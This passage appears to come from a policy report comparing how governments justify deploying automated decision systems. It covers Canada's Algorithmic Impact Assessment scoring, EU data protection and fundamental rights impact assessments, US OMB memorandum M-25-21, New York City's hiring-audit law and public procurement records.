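| Risk: data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Mitigation: consultation | 4 | 10 |
| Mitigation: data quality, fair procedure and privacy | 37 | 67 |
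| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The software adds up the risk points and, if the department has earned at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, takes 15 per cent off the total. It then divides the result by 169 to get a percentage. A system that scores 25 per cent or less is at Level I (little or no impact), 26 to 50 per cent is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75 per cent is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

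The score measures more than the harm a system might do, and questions about data are worth slightly more points than questions about impact. A system that scored the maximum for impact and type of decision, and zero on everything else, would get 60 points, or 36 per cent, which is Level II. No real system would score zero on all the other questions, but a simple program that uses little data to make harsh decisions will score lower than its effects on people might suggest. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the Secretariat sets the points for each question by weighing its importance against the others. Using personal data, for example, raises the score.

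The Secretariat has also changed the questions and points over the years, so anyone comparing published AIAs has to divide each score by the maximum of the version that the department completed. For example, if an earlier version had a maximum of 120 points, a score of 60 would be 50 per cent of that maximum but 36 per cent of today's.

### What one mitigation point can remove

Suppose a department wants a model to decide benefit claims, and its risk answers add up to 90 points. That is 53 per cent of the maximum of 169, which puts the system at Level III. The score is reduced by 15 per cent if the department earns at least 80 per cent of the 77 mitigation points, or 61.6. With 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 76.5, which is 45 per cent, and the system moves to Level II, but with 61 it stays at Level III.

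A department gets the same reduction whether it earns 62 or all 77 mitigation points, and it gets no reduction below 62. Consultation accounts for 10 of the points, so a department can consult nobody and still qualify. If the software rounds to whole percentages, the reduction lowers a system's level when its raw score is between 44 and 50, 86 and 100, or 128 and 150. At other scores it makes no practical difference.

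Under the 2023 text of the directive, the drop from Level III to Level II removes several safeguards. The most important is the requirement that a person make the final decision in every case, with defined points in the process at which staff step in. At Level II the system can decide alone. The department also no longer has to publish plain-language documentation on how the system works, make staff complete training courses, or prepare recovery plans in case the system fails. It must still consult at least one qualified expert, tell people that the decision is automated, and explain any refusal.

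The government revised the directive in June 2025. The draft for that revision, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the rule about the final decision and cut the recovery plans because another policy already covered them. It kept recurring technical training for Levels III and IV only. Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide by a company that sells digital services to governments, confirms that human intervention becomes mandatory at Level III in the version now in force.

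| Level | Who can decide a case | Experts the department must consult | Approval in the 2023 text | Approval in the 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | The system alone | None | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | The system alone | One | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | A person | One | Deputy head | Deputy head |
| IV | A person | Two | Treasury Board | Treasury Board |

A deputy head is the most senior civil servant in a department, usually called the deputy minister, and an assistant deputy minister is one rank below. In Button's account of the version in force, deputy ministers authorise Level II systems as well as Level III, which differs from the draft on one row of the table. If that is right, the 62nd mitigation point no longer changes who authorises the system, but it still determines whether a person has to consider a claimant's case.

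The reduction can be defended because it gives programme managers a reason to build an appeals process or an audit trail before launch, and because good safeguards do make a system less dangerous. But the safeguards that earn the points do not replace the one the department can then drop, which is a final decision by an official. An audit trail helps an investigator find out afterwards why the model refused a claim, whereas an official making the final decision may notice that the refusal is wrong before it goes out. Officials often defer to a machine's advice, as the Secretariat's own staff have acknowledged, so losing this check may matter less than it seems. A sliding scale would at least make less depend on a single point in the score.

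No score forbids deployment. A system with all 169 risk points would need the approval of the Treasury Board. Ministers could refuse it, but neither the 2023 text nor the draft sets out when they should. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which led to the 2025 revision, proposed listing uses that the government considers unacceptable, such as police acting against someone only because a model predicts a crime. The list would go in a different directive, on digital services, and would apply to kinds of use, whatever their score.

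### Who answers the questions

The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is normally responsible for completing the AIA, so the person who wants the system also answers for the form that determines how closely others will examine it.

Self-assessment has some advantages. The department knows its data and clients, and an outsider would have to learn about them from the department. Answering the questions early may lead staff to change the design. The Secretariat recommends a team with several kinds of expertise, and departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage.

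From Level II upwards, peer reviewers also check the answers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to begin by comparing the AIA with the project's documents to confirm the impact level. If the AIA needs correcting, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with the problem. However, the department chooses the reviewers, may pay them, and can publish a summary instead of the full review. The guide warns departments about conflicts of interest, such as when two departments review each other's systems.

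Level I systems need no peer review, so a department that underestimates a system's risk enough to place it at Level I also avoids the check that would have found the mistake. The Secretariat could close much of this gap by examining a random sample of Level I assessments each year.

Departments complete the AIA twice: at the beginning of the design phase, when the results can still shape the system and the department can still abandon it, and just before production (live use), to confirm that the answers match what the developers built. The Secretariat tells departments to publish the second version as the final result. A reader who sees a system at Level II therefore can't tell whether it began at Level III. If it did, the department may have improved the design, added safeguards or reconsidered its answers. Publishing both versions would take little extra work and would show which of these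 happened.

The Secretariat tells departments to "select the lowest score option" when they do not know the answer to a question. This is strict for the mitigation questions, because a department that does not know whether it has a safeguard gets no credit for it. For the risk questions, however, a department can get a lower score by not knowing the answers. If staff did not know the answers that added six of the 90 risk points in the earlier example, the total would fall to 84, or just under 50 per cent, and the system would reach Level II without any deduction for mitigation.

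Some answers are unknown at the design stage of any project, and scoring every unknown at the maximum would place many harmless systems at Level IV. That is a reasonable argument for leniency in the first assessment, but a much weaker one just before launch. By then the department should know what data its system uses and how it performs for different groups, and not knowing is itself a risk. Departments that buy software from a vendor are the most likely to lack this information. Scoring unknown risks at the maximum in the final assessment would give them a reason to press the vendor for answers.

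### The reasons that nobody had to give

For its first four years, the AIA measured how risky a system was without requiring the department to justify having it. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, who belonged to the Secretariat team that looks after the policy, identified this problem in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*. They wrote the review for consultation and did not speak for the government.

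Bitar and colleagues found that departments did not have to explain their decision to use AI. The AIA let a department select a business driver, such as lower transaction costs or better decisions, but did not require it to show that it needed automation to meet anyone's needs or that it would limit the system to those needs. Bitar and colleagues also wrote that public institutions had adopted AI without always having "a clear and demonstrable need", and that AI's popularity as an innovative solution had made it attractive. Around 80 per cent of federal institutions were exploring AI in 2019–20, and the government had more than 300 AI projects at various stages.

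The review also found that the directive required departments to publish their AIAs but set no deadline, and that some AIAs appeared only after the system had gone live. People could therefore be subject to a system for some time before they could read about it. The government's compliance framework allows for measures ranging from extra training to financial penalties for individuals, but the Secretariat had not taken any disciplinary action over the directive.

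Bitar and colleagues considered making departments meet a formal standard of necessity, but decided against it because general criteria would be hard to define and apply consistently. Phrases such as "substantially outweigh" in the American guides present the same difficulty. They proposed adding questions to the AIA instead. Departments would describe the user need, say how effective they expected the system to be and why, and explain how they would limit it to that need. They would also state whether they had considered a manual process, why they preferred automation, and what would happen if they did not deploy the system.

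These questions cover several elements that a justification needs, including the problem, the alternatives and the limits of use. But some of the proposed answers favored the department. It could describe the system as slightly, moderately or very effective, with no option for a system that might not work. The listed consequences of not deploying were all bad, such as excessive costs or missed performance targets. A department that expected no serious consequence would have had to choose "other" and write that in.

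The government accepted much of the review. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) announced new AIA questions about the reasons for automation and its effects on people with disabilities. From April 2023, departments had to publish the AIA and the peer review findings before launch. The amendments also extended the directive to internal services such as hiring and security screening, giving civil servants the same protections as the public. New systems had until October 2023 to comply, and existing ones until April 2024.

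The Secretariat's proposals in the fourth review came closer to requiring a real justification. Departments would say whether a system's effectiveness in meeting clients' needs exceeded its potential impacts, and how serious it would be for the system to wrongly include or overlook someone. They would also report whether clients, journalists or auditors had complained about the existing service, which would provide some of the evidence needed to compare the new system fairly with the old process. The first question is closest to the central one, but it is also the easiest to answer badly. In the fraud example, the answer depended on whether a wrong flag did more or less than £28 of harm, and a department could answer yes without estimating that harm.

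The 2024 draft also required an assistant deputy minister to approve a summary of how the system's use is fair, effective and transparent, and to send it to the Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat could check these summaries without waiting for a complaint, and would publish a yearly digest of them. Button still lists the lack of independent enforcement among the directive's weaknesses.

Departments must now complete, approve and publish an AIA before launch, and review and update it on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. They must also test and monitor the system's results and give people a way to challenge decisions. Button reports that systems older than 24 June 2025 had until 24 June 2026 to comply. None of the subjects the Secretariat lists for the AIA covers the conditions for switching a system off. If an update shows that a system has become riskier,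 the department moves it to a higher level with more safeguards and keeps it running.

### A reason on paper

An AIA for the employment insurance programme, which pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs, is an example of what departments write when they have to give reasons. The programme uses a machine-learning model to sort files whose benefits may need recalculating. In the French version, published on the Government of Canada's open data portal, the department writes that the model helps by "soulageant ainsi la charge de travail des agents" (relieving officers' workload). It adds that officers can prioritise cases where a recalculation has a significant effect on claimants or the programme, and that this improves the service.

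This is a sensible reason, and it is more specific than a wish to innovate. Officers with too many files need some way to order them, and starting with the files that matter most is better than starting with whichever arrived first. But the benefit goes first to the staff, and claimants gain only if the model orders the files well. The phrase "claimants or the programme" also combines two different priorities. Putting files where the programme paid too much first would serve the government's budget, while putting files where it paid too little first would serve people who are waiting for money. A forum testing this reason would ask how many files were waiting, which kind the model puts first, and how its order compares with a simple rule such as starting with the largest expected difference.

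The next answer is weaker. The department had to describe how it would keep the system limited to the client needs it had identified. It replied that it had deployed the model in strict compliance ("en stricte conformité") with the Secretariat's guidelines on automated decision systems, and that the Secretariat had overseen the government's use of machine learning since April 2020.

The Secretariat's rules set no limit for this model. They leave the department to set one and write it in this box, but the department's answer refers back to the rules. A useful answer would have named the files the model may sort, the ways staff may not use its ranking, and the person who checks. For example, it might have promised that nobody would use a file's position in the queue as evidence against the claimant. The department also describes the deployment in the past tense. It may only have updated the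 answer after launch, but if this was the original answer, it came too late to inform the decision.

The questions added in 2023 have therefore improved the record, but they don't guarantee good reasons. Before then, the public would have seen a ticked box about business drivers. Now readers can see the argument, find any flaws and ask the department about them. A peer reviewer can object to a poor answer, and the department can publish a response. But the form accepts any text, and the directive doesn't require the reasons to meet any standard before the system goes live.

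### How many assessments, and who reads them

Departments had published only five AIAs at the time of the third review. By August 2024 there were 22, according to Kaye. They included one by Transport Canada on a system for finding air cargo that might contain explosives, and one by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police on a tool for sorting images of child sexual abuse. Nearly half were about systems at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada.

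Twenty-two seems very few beside the 300 projects the government had in 2019–20, or the hundreds of systems on its later AI Register. But most of the difference could be lawful. The directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, so a program that transcribes meetings or forecasts snowfall needs no AIA. According to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to systems developed or procured after 1 April 2020, and departments must check compliance again when they significantly modify such a system. Research projects and systems in test environments fall outside the directive, as internal services did until 2023. Button adds that the Canada Revenue Agency, one of the country's largest users of automated decision-making, is exempt. The 300 also included projects in development, some of which may never have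 gone into use.

Dividing 22 by 300 therefore does not give a compliance rate, and the published totals do not show that departments complied. Bitar and colleagues thought that the pandemic and the cut-off date explained much of the low early count, but that many institutions might also not have known about the directive. The directive applied to systems that "recommend or make" a decision, and some departments concluded that a tool with a smaller role was exempt. The team responsible for the directive had meant to include any system that could influence a decision, even one that only reads the text in a client's documents, and the 2023 amendments replaced the wording.

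Departments still decide for themselves which systems are in scope, and they produce no AIA for the ones they leave out. The Government of Canada (2024) encourages departments to consider following the directive voluntarily in such cases. A one-line public explanation for each excluded system would do more to help outsiders tell a lawful omission from a breach.

The draft for the 2025 revision dealt with one way a department could avoid the AIA, which was to run a system as a pilot without ever deciding to deploy it. It defined a system as in production when it is in use and affects real clients, even if the department calls it a beta test. Under that definition, a department needs an AIA before it tries out a model on real benefit claimants, but not before a trial on old files that nobody will act on.

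Immigration lawyers have been the most visible users of the AIAs. Kaye reports that William Tao, an immigration and refugee lawyer in British Columbia, relies on them as the main public source of information about the systems that process his clients' applications. He and his colleague Mario Bellissimo have spent more and more time studying these tools, which can influence whether someone may work in Canada or must live apart from a spouse or child.

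Tao has criticised the AIA process, but he called one of the immigration department's releases "unheard of in terms of public disclosure". The department had assessed a tool that sorts work permit applications from young people on an international exchange programme. Along with the AIA, it released its Gender-based Analysis Plus, a study of how a policy affects people of different sexes, ages and backgrounds. Lawyers had asked for such studies before with little success. From this one they learned that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants.

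The attached study helped the lawyers because it described how the tool treats different people. They could not have learned from an impact level that country of origin mattered. Their experience is a good argument for publishing the supporting documents as well as the score, and for paying attention to who writes them. Benoit Deshaies, who co-wrote the third review, told Kaye that the quality of AIAs varies, although it has improved. IT departments often ran the early ones, and he doubts that technical staff without a background in law or human rights are well equipped to do so.

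Immigration lawyers also have the training to understand these documents, and their clients need them to do so. Most people affected by a federal system have no lawyer reading its AIA. A claimant whose employment insurance file was ranked low by a model could find the document online, but she would first have to know that the files were ranked.

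## Impact assessments required by European and American law

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) rests on government policy, whereas European law requires both companies and public bodies to assess impacts and gives regulators the power to fine. An organisation that neglects its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *WP29 proposes DPIA guidelines shedding light on high risk processing* (2017), an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

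### Necessity and proportionality in the DPIA

Article 35 of the European Union's GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. When an agency buys an AI system, the controller is normally the agency, not the vendor. The article's examples of high-risk processing are automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health or criminal records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. A model that picks welfare claimants for investigation would normally count as automated evaluation.

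The controller has to describe the processing and its purposes, assess the risks to people, and set out the measures that will reduce them. It also has to assess the "necessity and proportionality" of the processing in relation to its purposes. Processing is necessary if the controller could not reasonably achieve its purpose by less intrusive means. It is proportionate if the benefit outweighs the harm to the people whose data the controller uses. Article 35 doesn't define necessity, and Canadian officials rejected a necessity standard because they found it too hard to define.

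In the fraud example, the department would have to explain why it needs a model that uses many facts about every claimant, when a simple comparison with tax records does about as well. It might have a good reason, such as needing to detect a kind of overpayment that never shows up in tax records. But it would have to write that reason down before using the model on anyone's claim.

A DPIA still doesn't fully justify deploying an AI system. Article 35 concerns the use of personal data, so the controller must justify the data processing but not the choice of AI as such. The article doesn't expressly require the controller to test the system or list the alternatives it rejected, although it would struggle to show that the processing is necessary if the model were useless. The controller must seek the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one, but must seek the views of the people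 affected only "where appropriate". Under an exemption useful to governments, the controller may not need to do a DPIA if a law already regulates the specific processing and legislators assessed its impact when they passed the law.

Few outsiders read a DPIA, because Article 35 doesn't require the controller to publish it. The regulator sees it in advance only when the controller has to consult the regulator. According to Thomas Helbing's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (Article 35 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, that happens when a high risk remains despite the controller's safeguards, so a controller that judges its own safeguards to have removed the high risk doesn't have to consult anyone. Canada's 62nd mitigation point has a similar effect, but a Canadian department has to publish its answers.

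If the controller consults the regulator, the regulator has up to eight weeks to respond, or fourteen for a complex case. If it thinks the processing would break the law, it must give written advice and may use its other powers, including banning the processing. Article 36 also lets member states require the regulator's prior authorisation for tasks in the public interest, including social protection and public health. A country could therefore forbid its welfare department to run a fraud model until the regulator had agreed. Without such a national rule, the department decides for itself, and the regulator or a court might find fault with the DPIA only after the system is running.

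### What the FRIA leaves out

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. Its high-risk list includes systems that decide on welfare benefits, select job applicants or score people's credit. Article 27 requires some deployers of these systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first using them.

The duty to do a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples. Banks that score credit and insurers that price life or health cover must also do a FRIA, as the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* sets out. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, are exempt. An ordinary company that screens job applicants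 with a high-risk system does not have to do a FRIA, though it may well have to do a data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

The text of the article, on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, lists six contents. A department that wanted to run the fraud model could fill them in like this:

| Article 27 requires | What the department might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose | Staff check the claims that the model flags |
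| The period and frequency of use | Every night, for three years |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | All 100,000 claimants, and especially those with irregular earnings |
| The specific risks of harm to them | Late payments, and more wrong flags for migrants |
| Human oversight, according to the instructions for use | An employee reviews each flag |
| Measures if the harm occurs, including governance and complaints | A named manager and a complaints line |

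The department could complete all six items accurately without explaining why it wants a model. It doesn't have to describe the benefits, the alternatives or the cost, or give any evidence that the system works. The closest requirement concerns the system's intended purpose, but the Act defines that as the use the provider intends, so the department is confirming that it will follow the provider's instructions.

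Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) "consisting of" six items, and a deployer that completes all six has done what the article requires, even if it never justifies using AI. A lawyer might argue that the assessment implicitly requires a justification, because EU law allows limits on fundamental rights only if they are necessary and proportionate, so nobody could honestly assess an effect on rights without weighing the reasons for it. This is a reasonable argument about what a good FRIA would contain.

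Most of these deployers will have to write about necessity anyway, because their systems use personal data and also require a DPIA. The deployer must send the results of its FRIA to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the AI Act, with a narrow exception for urgent cases. The DPIA normally stays in the deployer's files. The authority therefore learns who might be harmed and who will handle complaints, but usually doesn't see the reasons for accepting that harm.

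Under Article 27, the deployer must notify the authority but can then go ahead immediately, without the authority's approval. The authority may still act later if the system breaks other parts of the Act. The public gets only a summary, which deployers that are public authorities must enter in the EU's database of high-risk systems. The deployer must update the FRIA when it considers that one of the six elements has changed. In similar cases, it may reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the system's provider, so the provider's analysis could replace the deployer's own.

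### The Digital Omnibus

No deployer has yet had to produce a FRIA. The requirement was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, came into force six days earlier and postponed it to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the new date is 2 August 2028.

When it proposed the Omnibus, the Commission argued that the AI Act's support structure wasn't ready, and the recitals of the final law give the same reason. Standards bodies were late, and so were the governments that had to set up national authorities, so complying by the original date would have cost deployers and providers more than was justified. This reason is partly convincing for the FRIA. A deployer needs an authority to notify. It also has to take account of the provider's information about risks,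 and the Omnibus postpones the provider's duty to supply it. But a welfare department doesn't need a European technical standard to work out which claimants its model might harm.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, and eight other organisations including Amnesty International urged members of the European Parliament to reject the law. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that the Commission should have dealt with slow preparation by providing guidance and resources, and that it relied too heavily on discussions with industry. On 16 June, Parliament nonetheless adopted the compromise it had already agreed with EU governments (Council of the European Union, *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading*, 2026).

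The critics' best point is that the AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to a system sold before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Under the recitals, the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on the market. A bank that starts using a credit-scoring product in 2029 could therefore argue that it needs no FRIA if the product was first sold in 2027, even though the bank decided to deploy it after the rules took effect. EDRi expects providers to rush products to market before the deadline. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, so some of the oldest welfare systems could run until then without being assessed under the Act.

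The Omnibus also changed how the two European assessments fit together. Under the old wording, a FRIA was to "complement" the DPIA. Now the deployer may refer to the relevant parts of its DPIA or copy them in, and the AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees the Act, must allow for this in its template. EDRi welcomed that the FRIA survived, since industry had wanted to remove or replace it, and accepts that cross-references could reduce duplication. But it worries that deployers will cite the DPIA and skip the rest of the FRIA. It says that most controllers concentrate on data security in their DPIAs, and that automation can harm people's rights without using personal data.

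That is a real risk, but the change could also help the authority see a deployer's reasons, if the deployer attaches its necessity assessment. Deployers don't have to do this, because the new rule covers only the parts of the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) that meet a requirement of the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), and the FRIA doesn't require an assessment of necessity. The AI Office could invite deployers to include one in its template.

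Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, will get documents about high-risk systems through the market surveillance authority. EDRi thinks this will slow them down and weaken independent oversight. According to the recitals, however, these bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask deployers directly for documents.

### American agencies and "high-impact" AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for US federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It requires agencies to follow seven minimum practices for any high-impact use of AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the decision. Agencies must presume that certain listed uses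 are high-impact, including deciding whether people stay eligible for benefits and detecting fraud in government services. Intelligence agencies are exempt. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers buying AI.

The minimum practices are testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, human oversight, a route for appeals, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. The impact assessment is the closest of these to a deployment justification. The agency must state the AI's purpose and expected benefit, with figures or qualitative analysis, and compare this with its existing process. The assessment must also cover data quality, costs and savings, plans for reassessment, and how using or not using the AI could affect privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept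 the risk.

| | DPIA | FRIA | M-25-21 assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Any controller of high-risk personal data processing | Public bodies, providers of public services, some banks and insurers | US federal agencies |
| The case for the system | Necessity and proportionality of the processing | Not required | Expected benefit, compared with the existing process |
| Costs | Not required | Not required | Direct costs and any savings |
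| Internal check | Advice from the data protection officer | Not required | Reviewer from outside the project |
| Outside reader | Regulator, if a high risk remains | National authority | OMB, if it asks |
| Who can refuse | Regulator, under its general powers | Nobody under Article 27 | The official who has to accept the risk |

On paper, the American assessment is the fullest of the three, and unlike the two European documents, it includes a comparison with the existing process. But only the agency itself can refuse permission. The reviewer and the signatory work for the agency that wants the system, and the memorandum doesn't require the agency to publish the assessment. Agencies did have to "safely discontinue" any use that didn't comply with the practices within 365 days.

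There are three ways to avoid this. First, the agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that the requirement would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency has to publish a summary, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) has agencies report waivers alongside their yearly inventories. Second, pilots are exempt if they are small and short and the chief AI officer certifies them. Third, an official can determine, and explain in writing to the chief AI officer, that a use on the presumed list is not high-impact because staff don't rely on its output as a principal basis for anything.

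### After the deadline

The deadline passed on 3 April 2026. Agencies had faced similar rules under President Biden since March 2024 and had asked for more time then too. In the 2024 inventory, 206 uses received extensions of up to a year, according to ICTworks' *Critical Analysis of 2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026).

Some agencies ran high-impact systems for months before finishing the impact assessments. FedScoop, a news outlet that covers federal technology, reported in January that immigration agents were already using Mobile Fortify, an app that matches photographs of faces against a database, while their agency was still working on the assessment. According to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, the FBI had not finished its assessments either, and its nine high-impact uses included facial recognition.

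For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short of the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and stopped using four others. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had not posted updates.

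AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a website that republishes OMB's data, gives the only overall count. Among 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory, agencies reported a finished impact assessment for 37 and one in progress for 91, and stated nothing about the other 317. The 92 per cent without a finished assessment did not necessarily break the rules, because the file may predate the April updates and includes systems that agencies had not yet launched, which need no finished assessment. Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445 uses but had deployed only about 90 of them. An outsider could therefore confirm little from the public record.

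Agencies hardly used the waivers, because a waiver removes one requirement at a time and must be reported to OMB, whereas reclassifying a system as not high-impact removes all the requirements. The Department of Energy reported one waiver, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that it didn't class as high-impact anyway. It also reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These may well have been sensible corrections, since a writing assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights.

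The Department of Homeland Security's changes are harder to accept. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department updated its inventory in July, more than three months late. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier description of the safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement also removed its safeguard entries for a licence plate tool, which it moved back to the pilot stage although the department had said the tool became operational in September 2025. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said that once the department decides a system is less risky, "the file gets thinner". The department did give a reason for downgrading a visa database, which it said works as an advanced search function.

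ICE also retired two high-impact tools, one that screened job applicants' CVs and one called Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely a non-citizen was to abscond while officials processed the case. The deadline may have prompted the retirements, but the inventory doesn't give the reason, and an outside researcher could only guess that Hurricane Score had not helped much. M-25-21 requires agencies to give reasons for starting or exempting a high-impact use, but not for ending one. ICE learned something about Hurricane Score in seven years of use, and other agencies that predict who will abscond would benefit from knowing what.

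The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) summed up the first year as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice". Part of the problem is that each agency judges both whether the rules apply to its systems and whether it has met them, and OMB is the only outside body that might disagree.

### When employers decide whether the law applies

M-25-21 binds only federal agencies, but some American states and cities have tried to regulate private deployers. Colorado's 2024 AI act, the most ambitious attempt, would have required organisations that use high-risk systems for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing to complete an impact assessment every year and show it to the state's attorney general on request. The assessment would have covered the system's purpose, benefits and risk of discrimination. In 2025 legislators postponed the act's start date from February to 30 June 2026,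 and in 2026 they began replacing it with a narrower law, so the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to deployers' current obligations in Colorado.

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must test the tool for bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. It also doesn't require the employer to say why it uses the tool or whether the tool finds good workers.

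The city's rules limit the law to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule people. An employer that treats the score as one factor among several can conclude that it has no duties, and it doesn't have to report that conclusion to anybody.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested the law within a year of enforcement starting. They had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other employers broke the law, used no such tool, or used one and decided that it was out of scope, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

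Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. This may be because most hiring tools treat groups fairly evenly. The published results are probably also better than those of audits overall, because an employer whose audit goes badly has good reason to reconsider whether the law covers its tool, or to stop using the tool.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. The auditors could not be certain of these cases, because they also had to judge from the outside which tools the law covered, but the gap suggests that the department's review was not thorough. The department relied largely on complaints, and it had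 received two in about two years. Applicants rarely know that software has scored them, and the law does not require an employer that decides its tool is out of scope to tell them.

The city could fix much of this by requiring every employer that scores candidates with software to file a short statement of whether the law covers the tool and, if not, why. The department would then have a list of employers to check, and employers that can now exempt themselves without telling anyone would have to claim the exemption in writing.

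## Procurement records

Most public bodies buy their AI systems from vendors. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities, five of which could not develop AI themselves. Buying a system produces procurement records, such as the business case, tender, bids, evaluation, contract and renewal. These records are meant to show that officials spent public money properly. Together they can also contain most of the justification for deploying the system, although nobody may ever assemble it.

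### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the department in the fraud example buys its model through an open competition. An official in the fraud team writes a business case to get the money. The business case is the natural place to say how much the department overpays, and to compare the model with the simple rule, more staff and no change. But the official usually wants the project, and the finance staff who check the document look mainly at the project's cost. The department's budget doesn't cover the worry and lost time of wrongly flagged claimants, so the business case can satisfy the finance staff without mentioning them.

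The team then does market research, and much of what it learns comes from vendors. Johnson and colleagues found that sales representatives strongly influenced how cities saw the benefits and risks of AI. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of false answers with the vendor. American federal agencies have firmer instructions. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) tells them to seek demonstrations in conditions close to real use. *GAO Releases Draft Guide on COTS Testing & Evaluation* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, released a draft guide to testing commercial products before buying them.

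The wording of the tender can rule out alternatives to machine learning before anyone bids. A firm offering the simple rule cannot compete if the department asks for a machine-learning model, but it can if the department asks for a way to find more overpayments while troubling fewer honest people. M-25-22 strongly encourages agencies to describe the result they want. It also directs them to state in the tender, when practicable, whether they expect a high-impact use, and to ask vendors for the information that the impact assessment will need.

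The bids contain the vendors' evidence, and a panel scores them. In one city that Johnson and colleagues studied, ten employees gave each vendor between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. They then met to choose three vendors for live demonstrations. Scores like these compare vendors only with one another, so a model that does worse than the simple rule can still win if the other bids are worse. The panel could avoid this by scoring the department's existing process on the same sheet.

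After signing the contract, the department can run an acceptance test on its own claims and refuse the model if the results fall short of what the vendor promised. A few years later, somebody has to decide whether to renew, and this may be the only time anyone must choose to keep the system. The memorandum M-25-22 starts to apply to an older contract at this point, when the agency exercises an option to extend it.

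| Record | What it can show | Who writes it | Can the public get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business case | The problem, the cost and the alternatives | The team that wants the system | On request, though agencies can often withhold advice given before a decision |
| Market research | Which products and other options staff considered | Staff, largely from vendors' material | On request, usually without the vendors' material |
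| Tender | The purpose and the requirements | The team and procurement staff | Normally published |
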